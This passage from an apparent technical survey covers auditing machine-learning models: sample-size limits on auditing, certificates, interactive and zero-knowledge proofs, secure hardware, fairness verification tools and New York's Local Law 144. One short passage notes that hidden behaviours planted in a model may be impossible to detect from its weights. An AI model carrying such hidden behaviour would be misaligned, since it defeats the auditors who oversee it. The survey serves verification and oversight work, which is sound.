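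For some classes of rules, auditing takes almost as much data as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class by taking 2d² possible inputs and choosing, partly at random, a large collection of rules that each approve exactly half of them. If every applicant repays, each rule is wrong about everyone it refuses, and the best rule is the one whose refused half contains the fewest real applicants. To find it, the auditor has to learn which inputs are common, and a small sample without repeats gives almost no information about that. With 2d² inputs, the auditor needs on the order of d cases to see the first repeat, and learning the class takes only slightly more.

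This result requires the accepted model to belong to the class. Otherwise the lender could propose a model that approves everyone, and the auditor could confirm from a small sample that its error rate is close to zero.

Competition between providers does not remove the need for data either. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers two provers and an auditor who has only random labelled cases. A dishonest prover can behave as though the worse of two models were perfect, and the auditor cannot refute this until the sample includes a case where the models disagree. If they disagree on 0.1% of cases, the auditor needs about 1,000 cases on average to find one.

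### Certificates that anyone can check

The protocol for Fourier-sparse functions requires the provider to answer new queries from every auditor. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes how a provider can instead publish a model and a certificate once, which each user can later check against their own data.

Their method applies to statistical-query algorithms, which learn from approximate averages rather than individual records. One query might be what share of applicants with debts above half their income repay, and the algorithm can use the answer to choose its next query. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can also take this form. An algorithm that makes k queries adaptively like this needs a sample of order √k/τ², where τ is the largest error allowed in an answer. It needs this many records because each query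 may depend on chance features of the data that earlier answers revealed. If all k queries are fixed before the sample is drawn, order log(k)/τ² is enough.

For an algorithm that uses no random numbers, the certificate is the list of answers that the provider obtained. The user checks it as follows:

1. Run the algorithm, using the published answers in place of new data, and reject if it does not produce the published model.
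2. Estimate all k averages from a fresh sample, each to within τ/3.
3. Reject if any published answer differs from the user's estimate by more than 2τ/3.

Every answer that passes is within τ of the true average for the user's population. If the algorithm provably finds a good model whenever its answers are this accurate, the published model is good for that population. With τ = 0.03, k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 64,500. Raising k to a million increases the sample size by only 36%, while √k grows tenfold.

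The provider's data may come from a different population, because the user tests the answers on their own data. A regulator in one state could therefore check a certificate that a lender produced in another. Ngo and Kim call this universal soundness. Completeness holds only if the two populations are the same, so a rejection does not prove that the model is bad for the user. The regulator could also protect the privacy of the people in its sample with little extra data.

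The method saves data but not computing time, because the user must rerun the whole algorithm. Ngo and Kim show that this computation is partly unavoidable in a broad family of protocols based on statistical queries. In these protocols, an auditor who makes q queries can check them all in one batch with a sample of order log q. But Mutreja and Shafer proved that the sample must be at least of order √d. The number of queries must therefore grow at least as fast as 2^(c√d) for some constant c > 0, which soon becomes impractical.

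A dishonest provider could also try many random numbers and publish the run that suits it. To make this harder, Ngo and Kim generate the numbers by applying a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, to the record of the algorithm's earlier steps. The provider can still try different records. After a million attempts, its chance of cheating successfully may be about a million times higher if the algorithm draws random numbers once, at the start. If the algorithm draws them in ten separate stages, the upper bound on the increase is a factor of about 3 × 10⁵³. The guarantee also assumes an idealised hash function and a provider with limited computing power.

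### The distance to deployed neural networks

None of these protocols can show that a deployed neural network is close to the best network of its kind. Even an honest provider would not know whether the claim was true, because training does not generally come with a proof that no better weights exist. For a class with a VC dimension d of one billion and ε = 0.01, the lower bound of √d/ε² is about 316 million labelled cases, ignoring constants. Real data may be easier than the worst case, but an auditor would need a reason to assume so. The protocols for Fourier-sparse functions assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which is not true of loan applications.

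Mutreja and Shafer define a more modest claim, that the model's error rate is within ε of what a specified algorithm would achieve on average. This claim suits training methods that work well in practice but have no proof of optimality. They verify it for some statistical-query algorithms, and Ngo and Kim's certificates cover many more. But a network with a billion weights could require a billion averages at each training step, so a certificate for 100,000 steps would contain 10¹⁴ averages. Most training programs also draw random numbers at every step, which would make the bound on a dishonest provider's chance of success useless.

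The theory is easier to apply when the class is only a benchmark. The audited model need not belong to the class for the inequality to hold, so an auditor can compare a neural network with simple rules. Suppose the lender's network has an error rate of 10%. The certificate for income cut-offs proved that every cut-off errs on at least 11% of applicants, so the network is more accurate than all of them. The auditor can make this comparison without access to the network's weights. The auditor should choose the benchmark, because a provider could pick a class of poor rules. The auditor also needs repayment outcomes for a random sample of all applicants, including people the lender would normally refuse.

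## Can a provider prove a measured score with few checks by the auditor?

A provider that cannot show its model is close to the best in a class can still claim a particular score, such as an error rate of 10%. The auditor could test this claim on a random sample without the provider's help, but this is expensive if an expert has to judge each sampled case. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris describe how the provider can do most of the judging, even though the auditor does not trust it.

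Suppose the lender also runs a chat assistant for customers and claims that 10% of its answers are wrong. An expert needs ten minutes to judge one answer. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true error rate is within 1 percentage point of 10%, and to reject it if the true rate is more than 6 points away. If the true rate is between 1 and 6 points away, the auditor may give either verdict. The gap between these limits, g, is 5 points.

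### Spot-checking

The simplest method has four steps:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of customers' questions and sends it to the lender.
2. The lender runs the assistant on all of them, has experts judge the answers, and reports every judgement.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the reported error rate is more than 3.5 points from 10%.
4. The auditor picks some of the questions at random, judges the assistant's answers itself, and rejects if any judgement differs from the lender's report.

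The lender must report its judgements before it learns which ones the auditor will check. As with the paired tests for age, if 1% of the judgements are false, 300 random checks will miss all of them only about 5% of the time.

A lender with a false claim has to falsify more than that. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on a sample of 11,805 questions is within 1.25 points of the true rate with 95% probability. If the true rate is more than 6 points from the claim and the reported rate is within 3.5 points of the claim, the lender must have falsified more than 1.25% of the judgements. The auditor then has a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified judgement with 239 checks, which take an expert about 40 hours. The sampling and the checks can each fail with probability 5%, so a false claim passes at most 10% of the time.

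| Gap g | Judgements by the provider | Checks by the auditor | Judgements the auditor would need alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11,805 | 239 | 2,952 |
| 1 point | 295,111 | 1,197 | 73,778 |

The provider does about four times as much work as the auditor would have done alone, because the calculation leaves a margin for error at each step. The auditor saves more work as the gap g shrinks, because its checks increase in proportion to 1/g instead of 1/g².

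The lender can also report totals instead of individual judgements, using a method from *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023). The auditor secretly picks one question. The lender states how many errors are in the whole sample and how many are in each half. The auditor checks that the two counts add up to the total, then names the half that contains its question. They repeat this with the named half until only that question remains, and the auditor judges the answer. If the lender's total is off by 1.25% of the sample, each search exposes the false total with probability at least 1.25%. This method shortens the lender's messages, but the auditor still has to judge as many answers.

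### How much work the auditor cannot avoid

Couteau and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better. Suppose the lender's claim is just accurate enough to accept, and the assistant then starts to fail on another 7.5% of questions. If the lender repeats its old judgements, the auditor can notice the change only by checking one of those questions, and finding one takes on the order of 1/g checks. The two parties together must judge on the order of 1/g² answers. Otherwise an auditor could play both roles and estimate the error rate from fewer cases than is statistically possible.

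An honest lender also has to accept some risk that an unlucky sample will lead to its true claim being rejected. To eliminate that risk for a claim such as 10%, the two parties would have to judge a fixed share of the whole population.

The auditor judges few answers but still has to collect on the order of 1/g² questions. If it collected fewer, a dishonest lender could act exactly as it would if customers asked easier questions, and the auditor's sample would be too small to reveal the difference. More communication with the lender does not help. Claims near 0% or 100% need fewer questions. If the lender claims that the assistant never errs, about 60 correct answers are enough for a gap of 5 points.

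The auditor can avoid collecting so many cases if it and the lender can run the same generator, a program that turns a random number into a test case. A short code then specifies the whole sample, and the auditor generates only the cases it checks. The random numbers could come from a public lottery held after the lender has fixed its model. The lender would judge the sample once, and any number of auditors could check its results. To cover 20 measures at once with a gap of 5 points, the sample needs 21,391 cases, less than twice the number for one measure. Each auditor must still keep its choice of checks secret until the lender has reported.

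The result then applies only to generated questions. If no event differs in probability by more than τ between the generated and real questions, the error rates on the two sets of questions differ by at most τ. The protocol does not establish τ, and establishing it may require a large sample of real questions.

### Fairness and calibration as averages

The same method works for any measure that the auditor can calculate from averages of yes-or-no values. The error rate is one such average, with the value 1 for each mistake. The demographic parity gap requires four. For the lender's loan model, these are the shares of all applicants who are

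- in group A (50%)
- in group A and approved (25%)
- in group B (50%)
- in group B and approved (15%).

Dividing the second average by the first and the fourth by the third gives approval rates of 50% and 30%. Equal opportunity also requires four averages, counting only applicants who repay, and equalized odds requires eight. To check calibration at a score of 0.8, the auditor multiplies the share of applicants who score 0.8 by 0.8 and compares the result with the share who both score 0.8 and repay.

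Division magnifies errors for small groups. If group B makes up 2% of applicants and 30% of its members are approved, the two averages for that group are 2% and 0.6%. If each is off by 0.1 percentage points, the calculated approval rate could be anywhere from 24% to 37%. To measure this group's rate as accurately as the whole population's, the auditor needs a gap 50 times smaller. The auditor must then make about 50 times as many checks, and the provider about 2,500 times as many judgements, unless they can sample the group directly.

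An unrealistic generator can also distort the results more for small groups. If a group makes up a share β of the generated cases, its approval rate among real applicants may differ from its rate among generated ones by up to 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 2% and β = 10%, this limit is 50 percentage points.

### When the two parties judge differently

The auditor's experts may disagree with the lender's even if everyone is honest. The same problem arises if the two parties use different language models as judges. An auditor who rejected the claim at the first mismatch would then reject most honest providers.

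Couteau and colleagues allow the two parties' scores to differ by any amount on a share ρ of cases, and by at most γ on the rest. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the average difference is at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

The claim is about the average of the lender's scores, but the auditor can obtain only its own scores. Disagreement between the two sets of scores can make a true claim look worse by κ and a false one look better by κ, so the auditor can tell them apart only if g > 2κ.

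For example, suppose the experts give yes-or-no judgements and disagree on 1% of answers, so κ is 0.01. With a gap of 5 points, the remaining margin, g − 2κ, is 3 points. An honest lender's judgements will differ from the auditor's in about 1% of checks. A lender making a false claim will cause mismatches in about 4% or more, because it has to move the reported rate by 5 points and disagreement between experts can account for only 1 of them. The auditor accepts if at most 2.5% of its checks produce a mismatch.

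In this example, with δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 194,868 judgements by the lender and 7,308 checks by the auditor. The auditor could have tested the claim alone with 8,198 judgements, so the lender's help saves very little. Under these formulas, that help reduces the auditor's work only when g is below about 5.6 points. But the formulas are conservative, and a large-sample calculation suggests that fewer than 1,000 checks would be enough here if the auditor chose the cut-off well.

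For scores with more than two values, the auditor counts a mismatch with probability equal to the difference between the lender's score and the score from the auditor's expert. If the lender reports 0.7 and the expert gives 0.6, this probability is 10%. Another version ignores all differences up to γ. It needs about a twentieth as many checks when ρ = 0, γ = 0.1 and the gap is 21 points, because it doesn't count an honest lender's small differences as mismatches.

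The condition on g excludes many realistic cases. The automatic bias detector in Chaudhary and colleagues' study agreed with people on 76% of cases. If a provider used such a detector and the auditor used people, κ could be 0.24, and the method would work only for gaps above 48 points. For yes-or-no judgements, no method can succeed when the gap is below 2κ, however much work the parties do, because the auditor's own judgements would fit both a true claim and a false one. The auditor must also know limits on ρ and γ in advance because the protocol does not test them.

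### Two competing providers

An auditor may only need to know which of two models is better. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman show that two competing providers can settle this with almost no work by the auditor, as long as at least one of them is honest. Their example is models that predict how proteins interact, where testing one prediction may require a researcher to make the proteins and image them with an electron microscope.

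The auditor asks both providers for the true answer in each sampled case. When they agree, the answer must be right, because one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the auditor runs the experiment itself, finds out who lied, and relies on the other provider from then on. The auditor therefore runs at most one experiment, however large the sample is.

If two models disagree on only one case in a billion, a random sample is not enough to choose between them, even though one might make twice as many mistakes as the other. Canetti and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the lower of the two models' error rates, for any ε above zero.

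To find which of two models has the higher error rate, the auditor samples only from cases on which they disagree. Suppose the answers are yes or no, so exactly one model is wrong in each such case. If one model's error rate is more than 1.1 times the other's, the worse model must be wrong in more than 52.4% of the disagreements. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of about 2,650 disagreements is enough to identify the worse model with 95% probability, however rare disagreements are.

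The auditor cannot find such cases on its own, so it uses a procedure called certifiable sampling:

1. The auditor puts all possible inputs in a fixed order and draws a random number, such as 0.37.
2. Each provider names the input at which the running total of probability, counting only cases where the models disagree, passes 37% of the full total.
3. The auditor verifies the running total and the full total, and keeps an input that passes the check.

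To verify a total, the auditor asks one provider for the sums over two halves of the inputs. If the total is false, at least one of these sums must be false, and the other provider points to it. They split that half in the same way and continue until a single input remains. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and this process takes 40 rounds. Many random checks can miss a small lie by a lone provider, but here an honest second provider leads the auditor to it.

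When predictions can be wrong by different amounts, the guaranteed factor is 3 + ε. A few large mistakes may account for most of a model's total error, so the auditor favours cases where the two predictions are far apart.

To find every disagreement between two arbitrary models, the providers may have to examine every possible input. The problem remains hard even if they can see the models' code, because a fast general method for finding disagreements could also be used to determine whether a logical formula has a solution, which computer scientists believe takes exponential time in the worst case. The work is manageable if each model depends on only a few known features.

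The number of ordinary cases the auditor must draw is also manageable if the auditor tolerates a small absolute error η in addition to the factor 1 + ε. The number is then on the order of (1 + 1/ε²)/η. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.001, this is 5,000 cases, ignoring constants, and the providers need the true answer for only a handful of them.

The stronger guarantee requires the auditor to know the probability of every input and to be able to look up the true answer for any input, and a lender's regulator can do neither. The theorem also fails if the two providers collude. Canetti and colleagues suggest that rewards for exposing a rival's lies could keep providers honest. They point to a related protocol for checking computations, which is already in commercial use.

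### Models that prove each answer

A customer who asks the lender's assistant one question can't tell from a 10% average error rate whether that answer is wrong. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to prove to a fixed checking program, called the verifier, that an individual answer is correct. The verifier must reject every wrong answer with high probability, regardless of the question or which model produced the answer. The model's ability to prove its correct answers holds only on average over questions.

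They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 12 and 18, a model gives 6 as its answer and the numbers −1 and 1 as a proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both inputs and that (−1) × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, even though it does not compute the divisor itself.

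The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

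In the last row, 2.6% of the answers were correct but lacked a valid proof, so a missing proof does not mean that an answer is wrong.

An auditor could also use such a verifier to bound the model's average accuracy without labels. If the verifier accepts a share β of answers and accepts an incorrect one with probability at most s, the accuracy is at least β − s. The auditor can estimate β from a random sample of questions.

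This approach requires a task with a reliable checking program. No short proof can show that an applicant will repay a loan or that a piece of financial advice is good. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

### Learned verifiers

When nobody can write a program to do the checking, the verifier can also be a neural network. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of checking whether code matches a plain-language description. A weaker, trusted model questions a stronger one about the code and learns from labelled examples when to accept.

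Such a verifier can have a low average error and still always accept certain wrong answers, which a provider could find and exploit repeatedly. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training the verifier to minimise its worst error, but this error can be measured only on the available examples. They prove that in an earlier design, where the stronger model sends a single message, the verifier's best strategy in the training game may lack completeness or soundness, even when a strategy with both exists.

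Some theorems limit the errors of learned verifiers. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) bounds the number of training problems and correctness labels a verifier needs to remain reliable when other models adapt their reasoning to its earlier verdicts. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that, under further assumptions, a verifier can learn to reject any faulty chain of reasoning, including kinds absent from its training data. The problems must still come from the verifier's training distribution, so a provider that can choose the problems may still be able to get faulty reasoning accepted.

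## What can be proved from the model's weights, open or secret?

Testing a random sample can put an upper bound on how often age changes the lender's decisions, but cannot show that it never does. An auditor who has the model's weights can prove that a statement holds for every input in a region by analyzing the model's calculations.

Suppose the lender's model is linear and approves an applicant if

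income − 2 × debt + 3 × group > 20,

where income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and group is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Consider everyone who earns at least $60,000 and owes at most $15,000. For all of them, income minus twice the debt is at least 30, so the model approves them whichever group they belong to. This proves that changing the group cannot change the decision anywhere in that region, which contains infinitely many possible records.

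The auditor can also find everyone for whom the group does matter. Members of group A need income minus twice debt to be above 17, and members of group B need it to be above 20. The model treats otherwise identical people differently exactly when this quantity is above 17 and at most 20. If few applicants fall in that range, a random test could easily miss the difference.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes auditing, which searches for a violation, from verification, which proves that none exists within a specified domain. Verification can produce certificates, but usually only for models of limited size.

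### Every input of a neural network

A linear model has one formula, but a neural network has many. In the most common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative, so it is either on or off. Each pattern of on and off neurons gives a different linear formula, and 100 neurons have more than 10³⁰ possible patterns.

Verifiers calculate with ranges instead of listing the patterns. If income is between 60 and 80 and debt is between 5 and 15, then income minus twice the debt is between 30 and 70. A verifier passes such ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a range for the output. The true output always lies within this range, but the range may be wider than necessary. For example, if the network subtracts income from itself, the result is always zero, but plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −20 to 20. When the range is too wide to settle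 the question, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses this approach to check a narrow form of individual fairness, in which changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. Its example is a tiny hiring network whose inputs are gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and up to five years of experience, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The output ranges for all 30 pairs together are inconclusive, so the method splits the pairs by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Any applicant with an output above zero is hired, so the method certifies these 12 pairs, or 40% of the total, as fair. A further split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. The remaining pairs include a real violation, since a woman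 with a score of 1 and three years of experience is hired but the matching man is rejected.

They tested 32 networks that predict income, credit risk, reoffending or how bank customers respond to marketing. The method certified between 19% and 99.8% of the possible inputs, and always finished within the 30-minute limit. It also found fairness violations in all 32 networks.

Twenty-five of these networks came from *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022), an earlier method that translates the network into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify proved 19 of the 25 unfair and left the other six undecided. Kim and colleagues found violations in all 25, so those six were unfair too.

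The largest network Kim and colleagues tested had 10,000 neurons, and the method settled every input in 101 seconds, but this network predicted reoffending from only six attributes. For each of the seven networks trained on those data, the share of inputs proved unfair equals the number of violations divided by 625, which suggests there were only 625 pairs to check. If so, an auditor could have checked them all with 1,250 ordinary queries. Another network predicted income from 13 attributes. Although it had only 128 neurons, 81% of its inputs remained undecided after four minutes.

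The percentages also give every possible record equal weight. One credit-risk network had more than 435 trillion possible inputs, and the method certified 58% of them. Real applicants are not spread evenly over those inputs, so the share of applicants covered could be much higher or lower. Kim and colleagues note that the method can use a realistic population distribution instead.

A provider can satisfy this form of individual fairness by deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, therefore consider this definition of fairness insufficient. A certificate is still useful when a model must take the attribute as an input, such as age in a medical model, and the auditor wants to know where it affects the decision.

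Recent work also tries to make models fair during training. *CertiFair* (2022) combines a verifier for pairs of similar people with a training penalty for treating them differently, but the penalty alone does not guarantee that they will be treated alike. Zhang and Sun start with a network that is provably fair because it has learned almost nothing, then restrict each training step so that it stays fair. They protect the sensitive attribute with randomised response, a survey technique that makes some answers random. Their method avoids verifying the finished network, which is often inconclusive, but it cannot certify a model that someone else has already trained.

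### Rates over a whole population

A guarantee about every input does not establish approval rates, which depend on how common each kind of applicant is. To prove a bound on the demographic parity gap from the weights, the auditor also needs a population model, a program that gives the probability of each kind of applicant.

The auditor can then divide the possible records into boxes, such as incomes from $40,000 to $50,000 with debts below $10,000. Suppose the boxes in which the lender approves everyone contain 28% of group B, and those in which it refuses everyone contain 69%. The remaining 3% are undecided, so the group's approval rate is between 28% and 31%. If the same calculation puts group A's rate between 49% and 51%, the gap is between 18 and 23 percentage points. Splitting the undecided boxes narrows the range. These bounds have no failure probability δ, because the calculation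 involves no random sample.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, a tool that works this way. In one example, a decision tree hires people based on college rank and years of experience, without using ethnicity. But in the population model, members of a minority tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. FairSquare proved that the tree hires the minority at less than 90% of the rate for everyone else. After the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the minority's hiring rate was more than 90% of the rate for everyone else.

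They then tested 13 small models that predict high or low incomes, each with three population models. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 cases within its time limits, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. It proved several decision trees unfair to women even though none of them used sex as an input. The verdict often depended on the population model. When the researchers assumed all attributes were independent, every model FairSquare could settle was fair, because sex was then unrelated to anything the model used. An auditor who accepts a provider's population model could therefore get a valid proof of a misleading claim.

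FairSquare could not settle any case involving its largest neural network, which had three inputs and two hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues combine boxes with the faster range calculations that verifiers use for individual inputs. Their method took under a minute to solve problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. It can still take impractically long in the worst case, because the general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Boetius and colleagues point out that #P-hardness does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. To test that, they created a harder set of income models with increasing numbers of inputs.

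Similar barriers apply to other models. An ensemble of decision trees combines the votes of many trees, and even deciding whether a given single tree always makes the same decisions as the ensemble is NP-hard, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

An auditor who accepts a tiny chance of a wrong answer can check far larger models. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, draw artificial people from the population model and run the audited model on them until the evidence is strong enough. Their tool, VeriFair, needs only black-box access. They used it to check whether a network with about 16 million parameters recognised dog sketches from other countries as well as American ones.

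With a failure probability of one in 100,000, VeriFair needed 14,000 artificial sketches and about five minutes. Lowering that probability to one in ten billion doubled the number of sketches and took about ten minutes. Each test required the success rate on foreign sketches to be at least 85% of the rate on American ones, but the true ratio was about 59%, so the network failed. When the researchers set the required ratio almost exactly at the true one, VeriFair had not finished after 96 hours. If the population model generates poor versions of foreign dog sketches, that also affects the audit's result.

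### Specifications that people can understand

For images, a guarantee about small changes to individual pixels may be of little use. An auditor is more likely to ask whether a face recognition model still works when someone turns their head by up to 30 degrees, and even a five-degree turn changes many pixels.

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such changes with a generative model, which represents each image as a short list of numbers. Ideally, one of these numbers corresponds to the angle of the face. The auditor specifies a range for that number, and the verifier passes the range through the rest of the classifier. For this to work, the provider has to train the classifier and the generative model to share a representation.

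The researchers compared this with training that guards against changes to pixels. On a standard collection of everyday images, their models tolerated 25% larger changes at the same verified accuracy of 88%. The improvement was 19% to 24% for chest X-rays, faces and pictures of towers.

The guarantee holds for the number in the representation, so it covers the angle of a face only if the number tracks that angle. The guarantee is also limited to variations around particular images. To decide whether the model is suitable for a new image, the user compares the image's representation with a range averaged over the training images. This check is sensible, but passing it does not extend the proof to the new image.

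Under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot be found efficiently even with full access to a model's weights. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists detecting and mitigating these behaviours as an open problem.

### Proofs about secret weights

Providers often refuse to reveal their weights, but they can still use cryptography to prove some statements about them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. The code does not reveal the weights, and the provider cannot feasibly find different weights that match it.

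The provider then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the lender, the statement could be "the weights behind this commitment turn this applicant's record into a refusal". Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain how modern systems produce such proofs. In outline:

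1. The provider rewrites the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with remainders after division by a large prime. It handles other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, by looking up the result in a table.
2. It encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials and commits to them.
3. The auditor asks for the polynomials' values at a few random points and checks that they fit together.
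4. To avoid a live exchange, the provider can derive the random points from a hash of its own commitments. Anyone can then check the proof later.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If there are 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The provider also adds random terms to the polynomials, so the values it shares do not reveal the weights.

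South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use these proofs to verify a model's score on a test set. The provider proves each output separately, and every proof includes the same commitment to the weights. The auditor can calculate the score from the outputs, or the provider can combine the proofs into one that reveals only the score.

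The table shows how long one proof took for several types of model. The last column multiplies this time by 2,952, the number of applicants needed to estimate the lender's gap to within 5 percentage points (1,476 in each of two groups).

| Model | Parameters | One proof | 2,952 proofs, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Small neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 15 minutes |
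| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 29 hours |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 5 days |
| nanoGPT (a very small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 95 days |

The time needed to create a proof depends on the number of operations, which is why the image generator was faster than the smaller transformer. A language model needs a separate proof for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, although the provider can produce the proofs in parallel. Checking a proof is much easier, and took less than three seconds even for the transformer. But the provider needed a 219-gigabyte file to create the transformer's proofs.

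A lender with a small model could therefore run a full audit of this kind. Bicakci (2026) reports in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that such proofs still take too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. One of them, Priveri, divides the calculation among several parties, who must not collude, and hides test inputs among the real ones. It took 22 seconds on a model with seven billion parameters.

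### Proofs of training and fairness

Other systems prove statements about a model's training or fairness. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZkAudit, which lets a provider prove that it trained a model on a committed dataset, then prove further properties of the data or model, such as whether the dataset contains copyrighted material or whether a service censors content. ZkAudit supports the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model, both much larger than the lender's model would need to be.

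Confidential-PROFITT lets a provider prove, without revealing the model or the data, that it trained a decision tree using a procedure that limits how much each split depends on group membership. This limit applies to the training data, so the gap between groups may still be larger among future applicants.

FairProof applies to individual decisions by small neural networks. It proves that a decision would stay the same if the applicant's protected attribute took any value and their other features changed by up to a certain amount. In effect, the provider runs a verifier on its secret weights and proves that the verifier ran correctly. OATH instead proves a measure of group fairness, then checks a sample of the answers the provider has given customers.

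A zero-knowledge proof can also prove less than it seems to. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system in which participants post encrypted entries on a public board, and anyone can use them to calculate demographic parity or equalized odds. The proof attached to each entry shows only that the entry is well formed, so a participant can still post false data.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is a faster way to show which model ran. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the software and settings when the model starts, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved model, and confirms that the signed report includes a fresh random number, so the provider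 cannot reuse an old report.

Bicakci proposes such a system for public agencies that use language models to assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring instructions secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but an applicant may want evidence that the agency used the approved model and did not alter the proposal. For each application, the system produces a signed record that links the original document, the cleaned text given to the model, the model and instructions, and the result.

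Models run at close to their normal speed in such systems, so attestation works for models far too large for zero-knowledge proofs. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Bicakci also stresses that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". The record can accurately show that the approved model assessed an application even if that model is biased.

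### What the provider has proved

A provider may prove one claim and advertise a stronger one. The table separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model produced this answer | Yes, if the model is small enough | Yes, if the chip is secure | Evidence that the input was the real application |
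| This model has this score on this dataset | Yes, at the cost of one proof per case | Yes, if the scoring program runs on the chip too | Correct labels and group membership |
| This model is fair on the population | Not alone | Not alone | A random sample from the population, or an accurate population model |

South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. If the test set is public, the lender can train a model to treat those particular applicants equally, and then truthfully prove that the model has no gap on them. The lender therefore has to commit to its weights before the auditor draws a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the proved decisions as it would if the auditor could run the model itself.

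This also closes a gap in the private retrieval of audit answers, where the lender could commit to false answers in advance. With zero-knowledge proofs, it has to show that every answer came from the committed weights. (The spot-checks used to verify a score are still necessary when people have to judge whether the answers are right, because no proof about the weights can replace that judgement.)

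The lender could still use a different model for its customers. To prevent this, South and colleagues suggest letting customers or auditors challenge past decisions. The lender answers customers immediately and stores what it needs to prove each decision, but produces a proof only if someone asks. If an auditor challenges 300 random decisions and the lender proves all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the lender used another model's answers for at most 1% of decisions.

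Together, these steps let the auditor estimate the gap between two groups in the decisions a lender's customers received, without seeing the model's weights. Suppose the auditor draws 1,476 applicants from each group after the lender commits to a model, and the lender proves the model's decision on each. The estimated gap is then within 5 percentage points of the model's true gap. If the lender also passes the 300 challenges and the groups are equally large, the model's true gap is within 2 points of the gap in customers' decisions. The estimate is therefore within 7 points of the gap in customers' decisions, with at least 90% confidence. But the auditor has to draw the applicants and the challenged decisions from the same population, and it needs the decisions that people actually received. If the lender chooses whose decisions the auditor can challenge, it can leave out the ones it made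 with another model.

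## How far are real audits from these guarantees?

Employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 must publish a summary of each bias audit, so outsiders can compare these audits with the conditions the theorems assume. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If the lender's model were a hiring tool, group B's impact ratio would be 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. The auditor must calculate the ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and every combination of the two, so the audit covers some of the intersections that a comparison of broad groups would miss.

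Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination under the four-fifths rule.

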